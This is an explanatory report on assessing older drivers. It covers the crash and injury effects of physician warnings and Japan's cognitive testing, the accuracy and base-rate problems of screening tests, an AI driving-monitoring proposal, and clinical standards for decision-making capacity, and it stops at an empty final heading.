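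The drivers were not particularly old, although Li and Mielenz titled their commentary on the study *Medical warnings reduce older drivers' risk of motor vehicle injury*. The typical patient was a 60-year-old man living in a city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning unfit drivers cuts crash-related ER visits, study finds* (2012). The diagnoses ranged from fainting and stroke to alcoholism and dementia.

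The warnings may also have done harm. Emergency visits for depression rose from 19.15 to 23.91 per 1,000 patients a year, according to DynaMed's *Physicians' Warnings to Unfit Drivers May Reduce Emergency Department Visits for Accidents*. That is one extra visit for every 210 people warned, or more than two for each crash avoided. The illness that prompted the warning could have caused some of this depression. Patients also made 0.66 fewer visits each to the doctor who had warned them than in the year before, but they saw doctors overall as often, which suggests that they were avoiding that doctor.

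### Did the warnings cause the fall?

People tend to see a doctor, and doctors tend to act, when things are at their worst. The year after a warning would then look better on average even if the warning did nothing, because the year before it was unusually bad. This effect, called regression to the mean, would be a serious problem here if doctors mostly warned patients who had just crashed.

The researchers answered that 98% of the warnings came before the patient had any crash of this kind. This helps less than it seems to, because crashes that send the driver to hospital are so rare. All 1,430 of the earlier crashes happened to the remaining small minority of patients. If about 610 of those crashes prompted the warnings that followed, they would account for the whole fall in the crash rate, yet those warnings would be only 0.6% of the total.

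A better safeguard is to leave the year just before the warning out of the comparison. *Physician Warnings in Psychiatry and the Risk of Road Trauma* (Lustig, Kurdyak and colleagues, 2016) did this for 23,145 Ontario patients with schizophrenia, mood disorders, personality disorders or addictions. These patients had 11.78 crashes per 1,000 a year in the three earlier years, about 28 per 1,000 (655 crashes) in the year just before the warning, and 8.17 per 1,000 in the year after it. Redelmeier worked on both studies and their dates overlap, so some patients probably appear in both.

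Lustig and colleagues found that the crash rate fell by 31% (95% interval 19 to 41) after the warning, compared with a three-year baseline that excluded the year just before it. If they had used that final year as the baseline, they would have reported a 71% fall. The smaller figure is still a substantial benefit, about one crash avoided for every 280 people warned. Among patients aged 70 and over, the rate roughly halved, but that group had only 68 crashes, so the interval just includes no change.

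Psychiatric admissions in the same patients nearly doubled, from 147 to 289 per 1,000 a year. Lustig and colleagues say the warning may simply have come when the illness was getting worse. This would explain the extra admissions and could also explain some of the fall in crashes, since a patient in hospital is not driving.

As another check on their result, Redelmeier and colleagues compared the same patients' emergency visits as pedestrians and as passengers before and after. Both rates barely changed, going from 1.30 to 1.29 per 1,000 a year for pedestrians and from 3.08 to 3.04 for passengers. If patients had merely become healthier or more reluctant to go to hospital, those visits should have fallen too. There was also no sign that people who stopped driving were hurt on foot instead. However, there were only about 130 pedestrian visits a year, so the researchers could have missed a rise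 of 15% or even 20%.

### Japan's cognitive tests

In Japan, where the evidence covers whole populations, pedestrian injuries do appear to rise. Japan introduced its test for drivers aged 75 and over in June 2009, and they take it at each licence renewal, every three years. At first, drivers whose results suggested dementia had to see a doctor only if they later committed a traffic violation. Since March 2017, all drivers with such a result have had to see a doctor before renewing, and they can lose their licence if they are diagnosed with dementia.

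Crashes in Japan were already falling, so a plain comparison of the years before and after would have credited the test with a decline that was coming anyway. The researchers used an interrupted time series instead. This method projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a bend in it when the policy begins. They also used people aged 70 to 74, who did not have to take the test, as a control group. Each month, they divided the rate among older people by the rate in the control group. Safer roads or a snowy winter should affect both groups about equally and leave the ratio unchanged, whereas the test should change it. For the 2009 test, the model was

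ratio = a + b × (months since January 2005) + c × (months since June 2009) + d × (months since June 2012)

Here, b is the existing trend, c is the change in slope when the test began, and d is any further change after June 2012, by which time every driver subject to the test had faced it at least once. The terms with c and d are zero before their starting dates.

*Effect of a cognitive test at license renewal for older drivers* applied this method to collisions per licensed driver from 2005 to 2016 and found no clear benefit from the 2009 test. Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara then looked at pedestrians and cyclists in *Increased traffic injuries among older unprotected road users*. Among women aged 80 to 84, the injury ratio had been about 0.7, and by mid-2012 it was 0.09 above the earlier trend, a rise of about 13%. Women aged 75 to 79 had a similar increase. Men over 80 showed no change until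 2012, but by the end of 2016 their ratios were 0.22 to 0.33 above the preceding trend.

Ichikawa and colleagues conclude that the test "increased traffic deaths and injuries among older people", presumably because some stopped driving and started walking and cycling instead. But they had no data on how people travelled, and the increase among men began three years after the policy did, which makes the connection harder to believe. Injuries per person were also falling throughout, with no visible change in the trend, so the result depends on how well people in their early seventies serve as a comparison.

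The stricter rules of 2017 had a clearer effect. *Association between mandatory cognitive testing for license renewal and motor vehicle collisions* (Inada, Tomio and colleagues, 2023) used monthly police data from July 2012 to December 2019 and the same control group. It estimates that drivers aged 75 and over had 3,670 fewer collisions than expected between March 2017 and December 2019 (95% interval 2,104 to 5,125). It also estimates that, over the same 34 months, 959 more people in that age group than expected were injured as pedestrians or cyclists (95% interval 24 to 1,834).

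That is roughly one added injury for every four collisions avoided, but the ratio compares injuries with collisions, and one collision can injure several people, in either vehicle or outside it. The estimate for pedestrians and cyclists is also much less certain, since its interval runs from almost zero to about twice the central figure. The overall effect on injuries could be clearly good, but determining how good would require more detailed data on their severity.

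### Why men and women fared differently

Men accounted for 88% of the fall in collisions, while women accounted for 83% of the added injuries, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study*, a news report that includes an interview with Inada. More older men than women hold a licence in Japan, so men were involved in more collisions to begin with. Ichikawa suggests in the University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety* that men gave up their licences voluntarily or drove less.

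It is harder to explain why most of the injuries were to women. For the 2009 test, Ichikawa and colleagues proposed that women are more nervous drivers and so gave up driving sooner when renewal became more demanding. But if many women had stopped driving after 2017, one would expect their collisions to have fallen, and they did not. Possibly, wives who used to ride with their husbands began walking to the shops when their husbands stopped driving. We can't test this with the police data. If it is right, stopping a driver can lead to the injury of someone else, who may never have held a licence.

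The researchers doubt that taking unfit drivers off the road explains the fall in collisions. Japan revoked only 674 licences in the first six months under the new rules. At that pace, about 3,800 people would have lost their licences by the end of 2019. Those revocations could account for the 3,670 avoided collisions only if almost every one of these drivers would otherwise have crashed within about a year and a half, on average. Nearly 30,000 other drivers had results that suggested impairment but were free to continue driving, and many apparently chose to stop. Inada thinks collisions fell mainly because fewer older people were driving.

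The way the researchers measured collisions fits this explanation. Anu Siren, a gerontologist who has studied Denmark's screening policy, points out in The Hospitalist that the 2017 study counts collisions per head of population, not per driver or per mile. If 10% of older drivers, chosen at random, gave up their licences, collisions per head would fall by about 10%, even though the remaining drivers were as dangerous as before. The earlier study, which found no benefit, counted collisions per licensed driver. This difference in method, alongside the tougher rules, may partly explain why the results differ.

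A policy that works by discouraging driving in general still prevents collisions. But it also seriously harms many people who stop driving when they could have continued safely.

### The shift to walking and cycling

Denmark introduced a cognitive test for older drivers in 2006, three years before Japan. Siren and Meng (2012), in *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits*, found that more older people died as pedestrians and cyclists afterwards. As Ichikawa and colleagues note, the study only compared deaths before and after, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise. All three studies of screening that looked for added injuries on foot or by bicycle found them, but two come from largely the same team using the same Japanese records.

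The shift is plausible because walking is dangerous for old people. Ichikawa and colleagues cite a British study in which people aged 70 and over were more likely to die on a trip on foot than on a trip in a car. In Japan from 2005 to 2016, 6.6 of every 100,000 people aged 80 to 84 died each year as pedestrians, compared with 2.7 as drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists make up more than half of road deaths there, but only 20% to 30% in Western countries, so the shift could be smaller elsewhere. That may be one reason the Ontario researchers saw no sign of it. People who stop driving might also stay at home if they have no pavements or buses, and so would not appear in the injury figures.

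Even if stopping unsafe drivers caused as many injuries as it prevented, it would change who was hurt. An older man who crosses the road on foot endangers mainly himself, but when he drives he also endangers other people. An authority that cares only about protecting others could accept that change, but one that stops him from driving for his own safety could not, because he might be in more danger than before.

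### Comparing licensing laws

Another way to estimate the benefit is to compare places with strict and lenient rules, but the results are mixed. In Cox's summary of American research, requiring people to renew their licence in person or take a vision test is associated with lower death rates only among drivers aged 85 and over. States that require road tests, knowledge tests or more frequent renewals for older drivers have no fewer deaths per licensed driver than states that don't. Cox also describes an Australian comparison in which drivers aged 80 and over had no fewer fatal and serious crashes where the law required medical or road tests at a certain age, and significantly more in some of those places.

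Road tests in two American states had different results. Drivers aged 75 and over in Illinois, which required the test, made fewer insurance claims than those in neighbouring states. New Hampshire's test, which the state dropped in 2011, showed no such benefit. People of that age in Illinois were also less likely to have car insurance, so the test had probably discouraged some of them from driving, much as in Japan.

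Studies of states that relaxed their rules give more support to strict ones. In *Examination of driver license renewal policies and older driver crash and injury rates*, urban drivers aged 75 and over had 30% more crashes in states that loosened their renewal rules than in states that left them alone (95% interval 14% to 49%). That seems a large effect for slightly less frequent visits to the licensing office, so other differences between the states may be contributing. *Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement* compared all the states and found that injury rates for that age group were only 3% higher where drivers renewed in person every other time instead of every time (95% interval from 11% lower to 20% higher).

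Laws that require doctors to report unfit drivers also have a mixed record. *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians Who Report Medically Impaired Drivers* cites some research that found fewer crashes and traffic violations with physician reporting, and other research that found no significant link between mandatory reporting and hospital admissions from crashes. The lack of a link can be consistent with the fall in crashes among warned patients in Ontario, because the Ontario research covered only people whom a doctor had warned, whereas a comparison of laws covers everyone on the road, including patients whom doctors never report.

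Lustig and colleagues say that doctors report fewer than 5% of the patients who are eligible to be reported. Alice Pomidor, a geriatrician in Florida, told Emery that American doctors worry about losing patients and about patients hiding symptoms. The number of sick drivers who are stopped may therefore differ very little between states with and without a reporting law.

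## How accurately can unsafe drivers be identified?

Researchers judge a test for unsafe drivers by its sensitivity, the share of unsafe drivers it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe drivers it clears. Both numbers are needed because a test that flagged every driver would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

Both numbers also depend on how a study defines "unsafe". Most of the studies below count drivers as unsafe if they fail a driving test on real roads. Crashes matter more, but they are so rare that studying them takes thousands of drivers or many years.

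### Short cognitive tests

Family doctors often use general tests of thinking and memory, such as the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA). These can pick up early dementia, but an expert in Healthed's *Elderly and fitness to drive* says that MoCA and a similar test have "little to no correlation" with driving on the road. In *Clinical Tests Predicting On-Road Performance in Older Drivers with Cognitive Impairment*, Krasniuk, Crizzle and colleagues (2022) found a weak relationship between MoCA scores and road test results among 100 Canadian drivers with cognitive impairment whose doctors had referred them for a full driving evaluation. The 56 who failed the road test averaged 18.0 out of 30 on MoCA and those who passed averaged 20.1, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

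The Trail Making Test part B, or Trails B, is closer to driving because it measures divided attention. The person draws a line connecting numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as fast as possible. With a cut-off of about 3 minutes 35 seconds, Trails B flagged 74% of the Canadians who failed the road test and cleared 62% of those who passed. With a cut-off of 3 minutes, it flagged 82% of those who failed and cleared half of those who passed. A lower cut-off misses fewer unsafe drivers but flags more safe ones, and researchers have proposed cut-offs as low as 90 seconds.

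Trails B did about as well among drivers under much less suspicion. In *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults*, Anstey, Eramudugolla and colleagues (2020) gave eight short tests to 560 Australian volunteers aged 63 to 94. Within three months, each volunteer drove for 50 minutes with a driving instructor and an occupational therapist, who did not know the test results. The therapist rated 68 drivers (12%) unsafe. Trails B flagged 75% of the unsafe drivers and cleared 64% of the safe ones.

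Not every study finds Trails B useful. *Strong evidence for age as the single most dominant predictor* found no relation between Trails B and the result of a medically supervised driving test (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.48 to 2.14). The interval is wide enough to include a useful effect, so this is only weak evidence against Trails B.

### Eyesight and visual attention

An eye test can establish quite well whether a driver meets the legal standard for vision, but it is less clear whether meeting that standard makes someone a safe driver. *Visual attention outperforms visual-perceptual parameters required by law* describes a study of 90 drivers aged 60 to 91, in which a computer test of visual attention best predicted performance on the road. The final sets of tests in that study and two similar ones included no standard measure of eyesight.

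Eyesight probably affects driving safety more than these results suggest. The participants were still driving, so few of them can have had very poor sight, and a measure predicts little in a group where most people score well on it. An eye test would still identify a driver with very poor sight from macular degeneration.

The best-known test of visual attention is the Useful Field of View (UFOV). A picture of a car or a truck appears briefly in the middle of a screen, and the person must say which it was. In a harder version, the person must also locate a symbol near the edge, and in the hardest, that symbol appears among distracting objects. The hardest version did better than Trails B among the referred Canadians, with 79% sensitivity and 74% specificity. The middle version missed about half of the unsafe drivers in Australia.

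### Clinic batteries

Driving draws on several abilities at once, so researchers also combine tests into batteries. The Multi-D battery measures how fast a person responds with hand and foot, how well they detect moving dots, and how much they sway when standing. It was the most accurate of the eight tests compared in Australia. Anstey and colleagues slightly improved its accuracy by adding the UFOV and a hazard perception test, in which people watch traffic videos and touch the screen when they see danger developing.

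*Functional Changes and Driving Performance in Older Drivers* reports similar results for other test batteries. One correctly classified 80% of drivers who had been in traffic incidents and 80% of those who had not. Another had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| Test | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trails B | Road test, volunteers | 75% | 64% | Anstey and colleagues |
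| Trails B | Road test, referred drivers | 74% | 62% | Krasniuk and colleagues |
| UFOV, middle version | Road test, volunteers | 51% | 86% | Anstey and colleagues |
| UFOV, hardest version | Road test, referred drivers | 79% | 74% | Krasniuk and colleagues |
| Hazard perception | Road test, volunteers | 75% | 57% | Anstey and colleagues |
| Questions on road rules | Road test, volunteers | 30% | 89% | Anstey and colleagues |
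| Multi-D | Road test, volunteers | 77% | 82% | Anstey and colleagues |
| Multi-D, UFOV and hazard perception | Road test, volunteers | 80% | 84% | Anstey and colleagues |
| Battery of visual, mental and physical tests | Traffic incidents, 407 drivers | 80% | 80% | *Functional Changes and Driving Performance in Older Drivers* |

Such figures are often too optimistic, because researchers choose the tests and cut-offs that best fit the people they report on. An earlier battery much like the Multi-D had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 70% in the sample used to develop it. In the Australian study, sensitivity was lower and specificity higher, but their sum was almost the same. So the battery seems to be about as accurate overall in a new group of drivers, although the balance between missing unsafe drivers and wrongly flagging safe ones changes.

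### On-road assessment

Most of these tests are checked against the road test, so errors in it affect all the figures above. The Australian examiners agreed closely on how safe each driver was, with a reliability of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they were watching the same drive, so their agreement doesn't show whether the driver would do better or worse on another day.

The pass mark also varies. The Australian therapist rated drivers from 1 to 10 and counted 1 to 3 as unsafe. The Canadian drivers passed if they performed at least half of 95 manoeuvres correctly and made no hazardous error, such as running through a stop sign. The same therapists gave the Canadian drivers both the clinic tests and the road test, so a poor clinic score may have made them stricter on the road. That would make the clinic tests look more accurate than they are.

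*Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments* reviewed a dozen road tests. Most were reasonably reliable, but the evidence for each was poor because so few studies had examined it. A road test is still the closest of these instruments to ordinary driving, and the driver can see what he did wrong more easily than he could from a score on a test of connecting letters and numbers.

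### Why most of the drivers a test flags can be safe

Even a fairly accurate test flags more fit drivers than unfit ones when few of the people who take it are unfit. Suppose 1,000 drivers, 50 of them unfit, take a test that is right 80% of the time for both fit and unfit drivers. It flags 40 of the 50 unfit drivers and 190 of the 950 fit drivers, so 83% of the 230 people it flags are false positives.

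The assumption that 5% of drivers are unfit is realistic for a whole age group. When New Zealand still had a compulsory road test for its oldest drivers, the New Zealand Association of Occupational Therapists' *Review of Older Persons Driver Licensing Policy* cited official information that about 4% of the 27,000 people taking it would have problems.

The result changes if only people already suspected of being unfit to drive take the test. The right-hand column below assumes that 56% of them are unfit, which is the share of referred Canadian drivers who failed the road test.

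| | 1,000 drivers in general | 1,000 drivers under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit, flagged | 40 | 448 |
| Fit, flagged | 190 | 88 |
| Unfit, cleared | 10 | 112 |
| Fit, cleared | 760 | 352 |
| Share of flagged drivers who are fit | 83% | 16% |
| Share of cleared drivers who are unfit | 1% | 24% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. Among drivers under suspicion, failing it is much stronger evidence of being unfit, but passing is less reassuring because nearly a quarter of those who pass are unfit.

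In a published Australian study, 12% of the drivers were unsafe, and at most a third of the people flagged by any single test were actually unsafe. In a Canadian study, 77% of the people flagged by the hardest version of the Useful Field of View (UFOV) test failed the road test, but so did 24% of those it cleared.

Both teams chose cut-offs that made sensitivity plus specificity as large as possible, which treats a percentage point of each as equally valuable. In the general group of 1,000 drivers, an extra point of specificity means 9.5 fewer fit drivers are wrongly flagged, while an extra point of sensitivity means 0.5 more unfit drivers are correctly flagged. Giving up a point of specificity for a point of sensitivity therefore makes sense in this group only if missing an unfit driver does at least 19 times as much harm as flagging a fit one.

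The harm of a false positive depends on what happens to the driver next. Anstey and colleagues propose using short tests to decide who should take a road test, so a fit driver who is flagged might lose only a morning. If a second test were also right 80% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag 70 of the 230 people flagged by the first test. False positives would fall from 190 to 38, but the two tests together would miss 18 of the 50 unfit drivers, compared with 10 for the first test alone.

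Follow-up tests help only if people can get them. In Scoop's *Urgent Call For Revised Driving Licence Procedures For Seniors*, the New Zealand pensioners' group Grey Power reported that members had paid $700 to $1,200 for an assessment. Some whom doctors referred again two years later gave up their licences because of the cost and effort. A false positive can therefore lead someone to stop driving even when no one has ruled them unfit.

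### New Zealand drops a routine test as Britain plans one

On 15 September 2026, New Zealand's college of family doctors advised its members to stop giving older drivers cognitive tests merely because of their age. The advice followed a review in which Ngaire Kerse and Ruth Teh of the University of Auckland found that the evidence did not support routinely testing the cognition of physically and mentally healthy older people (News Wire, *GPs told to drop routine cognitive tests for older drivers*, 2026). Widely used tests such as MoCA and the Mini-ACE gave some indication of overall thinking ability but did not accurately predict how a person would drive.

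These tests had affected people's licences. The Bay of Plenty Times described Eddie Bruce, 80, who failed two of them and received a licence for one year instead of two. His wife relied on him to drive because her eyesight prevented her from driving.

Drivers in New Zealand still need a medical certificate to renew their licences at 75, at 80 and every two years after that. Doctors can still test a patient's thinking if they have a specific concern or don't know the patient well enough to judge. If the result suggests impairment, the guidance describes the Trail Making Test as a better indicator of driving ability. Doctors who remain unsure can refer the patient for a free road test or a fuller assessment by an occupational therapist. The guidance keeps the rule that people with moderate or severe dementia are not fit to drive.

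The base rates support testing drivers only after a doctor suspects they are unsafe, provided that doctors suspect the right people. But doctors make mistakes too, and a routine test might catch an unsafe driver whose doctor has noticed nothing. Doctors may also hold back to protect their relationships with patients. *Assessing fitness to drive in older people* (Wallis, Matthews and Spurling, 2020) reports this concern in Australia too.

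In Britain, drivers renewing their licences from the age of 70 currently declare their own fitness to drive. News outlets reported on 26 November 2026 that the government planned to require eyesight tests from that age. BriefTea's *Over-70s Face Eye Tests Every Three Years To Keep Driving*, a summary of a report in The Independent, says drivers would take the test every three years. The licensing agency would receive the results and could revoke the licences of people below the legal standard. The change could affect nearly six million drivers, according to IBTimes UK's *Could Your Eyesight Cost You Your Driving Licence?* (2026). The Independent reported that an announcement was expected within weeks. As of 27 November, the government had not published the final details, according to IBTimes UK's *Association of Optometrists, Drivers Aged Over 70 Support Reported UK Elderly Driver* (2026).

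The two policies are less contradictory than they seem. An eye test directly measures something the law requires, and many people who fail it can keep driving with new glasses, whereas a failed memory test has no such easy remedy. The gain from eye tests may be modest, though. The College of Optometrists' *Poor driver eyesight putting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists at risk* (2026) links drivers' poor eyesight to just over 400 crashes a year. That figure is for drivers in general, so tests from age 70 could prevent only some of these crashes, but the true number may be higher because police may miss cases where poor sight played a part.

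One British recommendation conflicts with New Zealand's decision. A 91-year-old driver with dementia-related impairment lost control of her car and killed Xander Irvine. GB News' *Elderly motorists could face 'extra driving lesson'* reports that Sheriff Principal Nigel Ross, the judge who examined the death, recommended that drivers aged 80 or over have to pass a short cognitive assessment before renewing their licences. The case shows the harm an undetected unfit driver can cause, but not how many fit drivers the assessment would flag or whether it would have identified this driver.

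### AI assessment from everyday driving

A car can observe its driver for months, while a doctor or examiner sees them for an hour at most. *AIoT-based Continuous, Contextualized, and Explainable Driving Assessment for Older Adults* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AURA that would use this longer observation. Sensors would record steering, braking and the driver's movements, and software in the car would combine these small actions into longer patterns. The software is meant to separate the effects of ageing from those of traffic, road layout and weather, then explain its findings to drivers, families and doctors.

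AURA is still a research plan. Its designers, Liu and colleagues, examined driving records from 2,402 older people in LongROAD, the American study of older drivers, and from 414 people in another project, DRIVES, who had together driven more than 878,000 miles. Neither set of records has reliable information about the driver's surroundings, so it can be unclear whether a woman who starts braking harder is losing concentration or has a new pedestrian crossing on her route. Liu and colleagues conclude that current methods based on driving data "still cannot reliably identify early changes in driving capability".

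Liu and colleagues also tested ten people aged 65 and over and ten younger adults in a simulator. The older drivers used the accelerator less, increased their braking more slowly and moved their heads more often and more widely. They interpret the head movements as a way to compensate for weaker eyesight and attention. If so, software that treated every departure from a younger person's driving as a fault could penalise people for being careful. The experiment compared older with younger drivers, so it cannot show which of these differences, if any, separate safe from unsafe drivers.

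Other evidence suggests that ordinary driving contains useful signals. Krasniuk, Mychael and Crizzle (2022), in *Driving Errors Predicting Pass/Fail On-Road Assessment Outcomes Among Cognitively Impaired Older Drivers*, studied 80 people and found that errors in speed and lane-keeping strongly predicted who failed the road test. On each measure, a randomly chosen driver who failed would have a worse record than a randomly chosen driver who passed about 85% of the time. A car can record both measures, but in this study they came from the drive the examiner was marking, so some agreement with the test result was inevitable. Stefanidis, Larue and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying neuropsychological correlates of driving performance in older adults*, found only small to moderate links between driving performance and separate cognitive tests. For example, people whose reaction times varied more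 also kept a less steady distance from the car ahead.

Continuous monitoring also gives a system more chances to be wrong. Suppose a car assesses its driver every day and wrongly flags a fit driver on 1% of days. If the errors were independent, 97% of fit people who drove daily would have at least one false alarm within a year. The car could prevent most of these by averaging its assessments over several months, which removes random errors. It would still make persistent errors, such as flagging a good driver who swerves every day to avoid potholes on the lane where he lives.

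### Is detecting impairment the same as predicting crashes?

Several systems, including the one in the Japanese patent, look for signs of dementia or milder cognitive decline, but people with these conditions are not always unsafe drivers. A column in the Northern Advocate describes a New Zealand study in which 34 drivers with diagnosed dementia took a road test. Only six failed, and 19 kept their full driving privileges. A car that detected dementia perfectly and locked out everyone who had it would have stopped 28 people who did not fail. The sample is small, and the referred Canadians failed far more often, so the proportion depends on how advanced the illness is and who takes the test. The Goodfellow Unit, which produces guidance for New Zealand doctors, advises that some people with mild dementia are safe to drive and others are not, and that cognitive tests don't predict which.

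Mielenz, Durbin and colleagues (2017), in *Select physical performance measures and driving outcomes in older adults*, reviewed 13 studies of walking, balance and strength. Slow walkers did worse on the road in two studies, but they found no link between walking speed and crashes. They also warn that deciding who may drive by diagnosis alone would restrict too many safe drivers, because most of the relevant conditions raise crash risk only slightly or moderately.

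Drivers who are more likely to fail a road test do not always have more crashes. Among volunteers in Brisbane, Australia, 25 of 124 people with eye disease drove unsafely in a road test, compared with 9 of 129 without it. Yet about 27% of each group had been in at least one collision in the previous five years. The two groups drove similar distances, so lower mileage does not explain the result. People with eye disease may choose easier routes and times than an examiner does, or their sight may have worsened only recently. The sample would also exclude anyone who had stopped driving after a bad crash.

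Predicting which individuals will crash is harder still, because luck plays such a large part. Even among patients whom doctors in Ontario warned, fewer than five in every 1,000 a year crashed badly enough to need emergency care before the warning. At that rate, if a test could identify 80% of the people who would have such a crash in the coming year and clear 80% of the rest, about 98% of those it flagged would not have one. The test could still be useful, because a dangerous driver can go years without crashing. But a system should be judged on whether the people it flags crash more often as a group, and by how much, rather than on whether each of them eventually crashes.

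### Who bears the errors?

A test can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about some people than others. The best combination of tests in the Australian study wrongly flagged 8% of safe drivers with cognitive impairment and 29% of safe drivers with eye disease. The published figures may reflect a separate cut-off for each group, so the gap might change if both groups had to meet the same one.

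Language and schooling can also distort test results. New Zealand's guidance recommends a separate test for Māori patients aged 55 and over, and another for people whose first language is not English or who have limited literacy. It describes the Trail Making Test as the better indicator of driving ability, but part B requires people to recite the alphabet in their heads. Someone who grew up with a different script might be slow at this and still drive well.

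Women and drivers with little schooling are also underrepresented in some of the research. Men made up 79% of the referred Canadians and 63% of the Australian volunteers, and half of the Australians had at least 15 years of education. Cut-offs that suit these samples may be less accurate for other drivers.

If age really is among the best predictors of a road-test result, software that uses it will make fewer errors overall. But an 88-year-old who drives as well as a 68-year-old would then have to perform better than the younger driver to be cleared, and would be more likely to be stopped by mistake. Leaving age out would not entirely solve this, because slower braking and wider head movements can still reveal a driver's age.

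## How do clinicians judge whether a person can make a decision?

The main methods for judging whether people have the capacity to make their own decisions come from hospitals, where doctors need to know whether a patient's consent or refusal is valid. A road test shows how well people drive, but not whether they have the capacity to decide for themselves about driving.

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and poor circulation who has a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and would rather die with her body intact. Her doctor of 15 years has seen her grow more confused over the past year and thinks she is now depressed.

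If she has capacity, her doctors have to accept her refusal, even though she will probably die without the operation. If she lacks it, someone else makes the decision and may consent to the operation against her wishes. Her confusion and depression aren't enough to show whether she has capacity. By Appelbaum's figures, only 20% to 25% of people admitted to hospital with depression are impaired in any of the abilities that make up capacity. More than half of people with mild to moderate dementia may be impaired in at least one of these abilities, and everyone with more severe dementia lacks capacity.

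### The four abilities

Legal standards vary from place to place, but they generally require four abilities. The simplest is communicating a choice. The doctor asks a patient whether she has decided about a proposed operation and, if so, what she decided. She fails if she cannot indicate any choice, or if her illness makes her change her mind so often that nobody could act on what she says. Someone who cannot speak after a stroke can still pass by blinking or lifting a finger.

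Understanding means grasping the basic facts. The doctor asks her to explain what is wrong with her foot, what the surgeons propose, the benefits and risks, the alternatives, and what may happen without treatment. She is asked to use her own words because people can repeat a sentence without understanding it. She fails this part if she still cannot give the gist after someone has explained it clearly.

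Appreciation means accepting that the facts apply to oneself. The doctor asks what the patient believes is wrong with her and what she thinks will happen without treatment. Patients most often lack appreciation because of delusions or extreme denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a confused old woman with gangrene who could repeat her surgeons' view that she might die without an amputation, but who also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed.

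A person can reject a diagnosis without having lost touch with reality. A Christian Scientist may believe that only prayer can heal, and doctors have to distinguish such a belief from a delusion. A driver who disputes a failed memory test is a different case, because many safe drivers fail those tests and he may well be right.

Reasoning means comparing the options in light of what one wants. The doctor asks a patient who is refusing an operation how she reached her decision and why refusing seems better to her. She fails if she cannot weigh the consequences or give any reason for her choice, but not just because the doctor would have chosen differently. If she says that a few more years matter less to her than keeping her body whole, her refusal follows from her own values.

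A doctor could ask similar questions of a man with early dementia who wants to keep driving. The doctor would check whether he can describe what the examiner found, whether he accepts that he himself drifted out of his lane, and whether he can compare keeping the car with using taxis and explain his preference.

### The assessment, step by step

A doctor starts by presuming that the patient has capacity, and needs some reason for doubt, such as the woman's growing confusion, before assessing her formally. Appelbaum thinks only people at the very bottom of the range of ability should lose the right to decide.

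One reason for this restraint is that an assessment can itself do harm. *Capacity Reconceptualized* (2024) proposes that doctors treat challenging someone's capacity as a medical intervention with side effects, and avoid it when the result is unlikely to change the treatment. Patients in Ontario visited their doctor less often after the doctor warned them about driving, and challenging a patient's capacity might strain the relationship in the same way.

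Clinicians judge capacity for one decision at a time. A woman might be unable to weigh up whether to have an amputation but able to choose which relative should speak for her. A man who can no longer manage his investments may still be able to decide whether to sell his car.

Before asking questions, the assessor makes sure the patient has the relevant facts. Appelbaum warns against assuming that anyone has explained them properly, so the assessor either explains them himself or has the treating doctor do so again in front of him. He should usually tell the patient what the assessment is for, though he does not need her consent to do it.

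If a patient does badly on a capacity assessment, doctors look for a cause they can treat. Fever, low oxygen, kidney failure and sedatives can impair thinking. Treating a psychiatric illness may help, and so may a slower, fuller explanation. A trusted friend in the room can help a frightened patient concentrate, and people with dementia may think more clearly in familiar surroundings. Because a patient's state can change, Appelbaum recommends assessing her on at least two occasions before concluding that she lacks capacity.

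Someone else should decide only then, unless the treatment is too urgent to wait. Doctors first look for instructions the patient wrote in advance or a person she chose to decide for her. Otherwise they usually turn to the family, starting with the spouse, then adult children, parents and siblings. If relatives cannot agree, a court may have to decide. In an emergency, doctors can give appropriate care by presuming that a reasonable person would have agreed to it.

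Doctors usually decide whether a patient is competent without going to court. Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso wrote in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) that only a court could formally find a patient incompetent, and that the clinician's role was to gather information. In his 2007 article, Appelbaum defends leaving most findings to doctors because sending every doubtful case to a judge would probably bring both medicine and the courts to a halt.

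### England's Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 put much of this procedure into law in England and Wales. *Taking capacity seriously?* sets out the Act's three principles on capacity. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed. An unwise decision is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity. Anyone who makes a decision for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests.

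Under the Act, people lack capacity if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Failing at any one of these is enough, as *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* explains, but it must result from an impairment of the mind or brain, so a healthy man who ignores good advice out of stubbornness keeps the right to decide. The Act also ties capacity to a particular decision at a particular time, so a person's ability to make other decisions is irrelevant, according to *Undisclosed probing into decision-making capacity*.

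The English list includes retaining information, which is not among Appelbaum's four abilities, and does not mention appreciation. Some researchers think "use" covers appreciation, because people do not use information they don't believe, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no real consensus. A driver with a failing memory may still meet the retention requirement, because the Act accepts that someone may hold the facts for only a short time and still be able to decide. For example, a man who discusses his road test sensibly in the morning and chooses to stop driving may have been able to make that decision, even if he has forgotten the conversation by evening.

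The Court of Protection, which hears disputes under the Act, can rule definitively on whether someone has capacity, but the vast majority of cases never reach court, according to the legal article *Mental capacity*. So in England, as in America, the outcome usually depends on the person doing the assessment.

### How reliable are these judgements?

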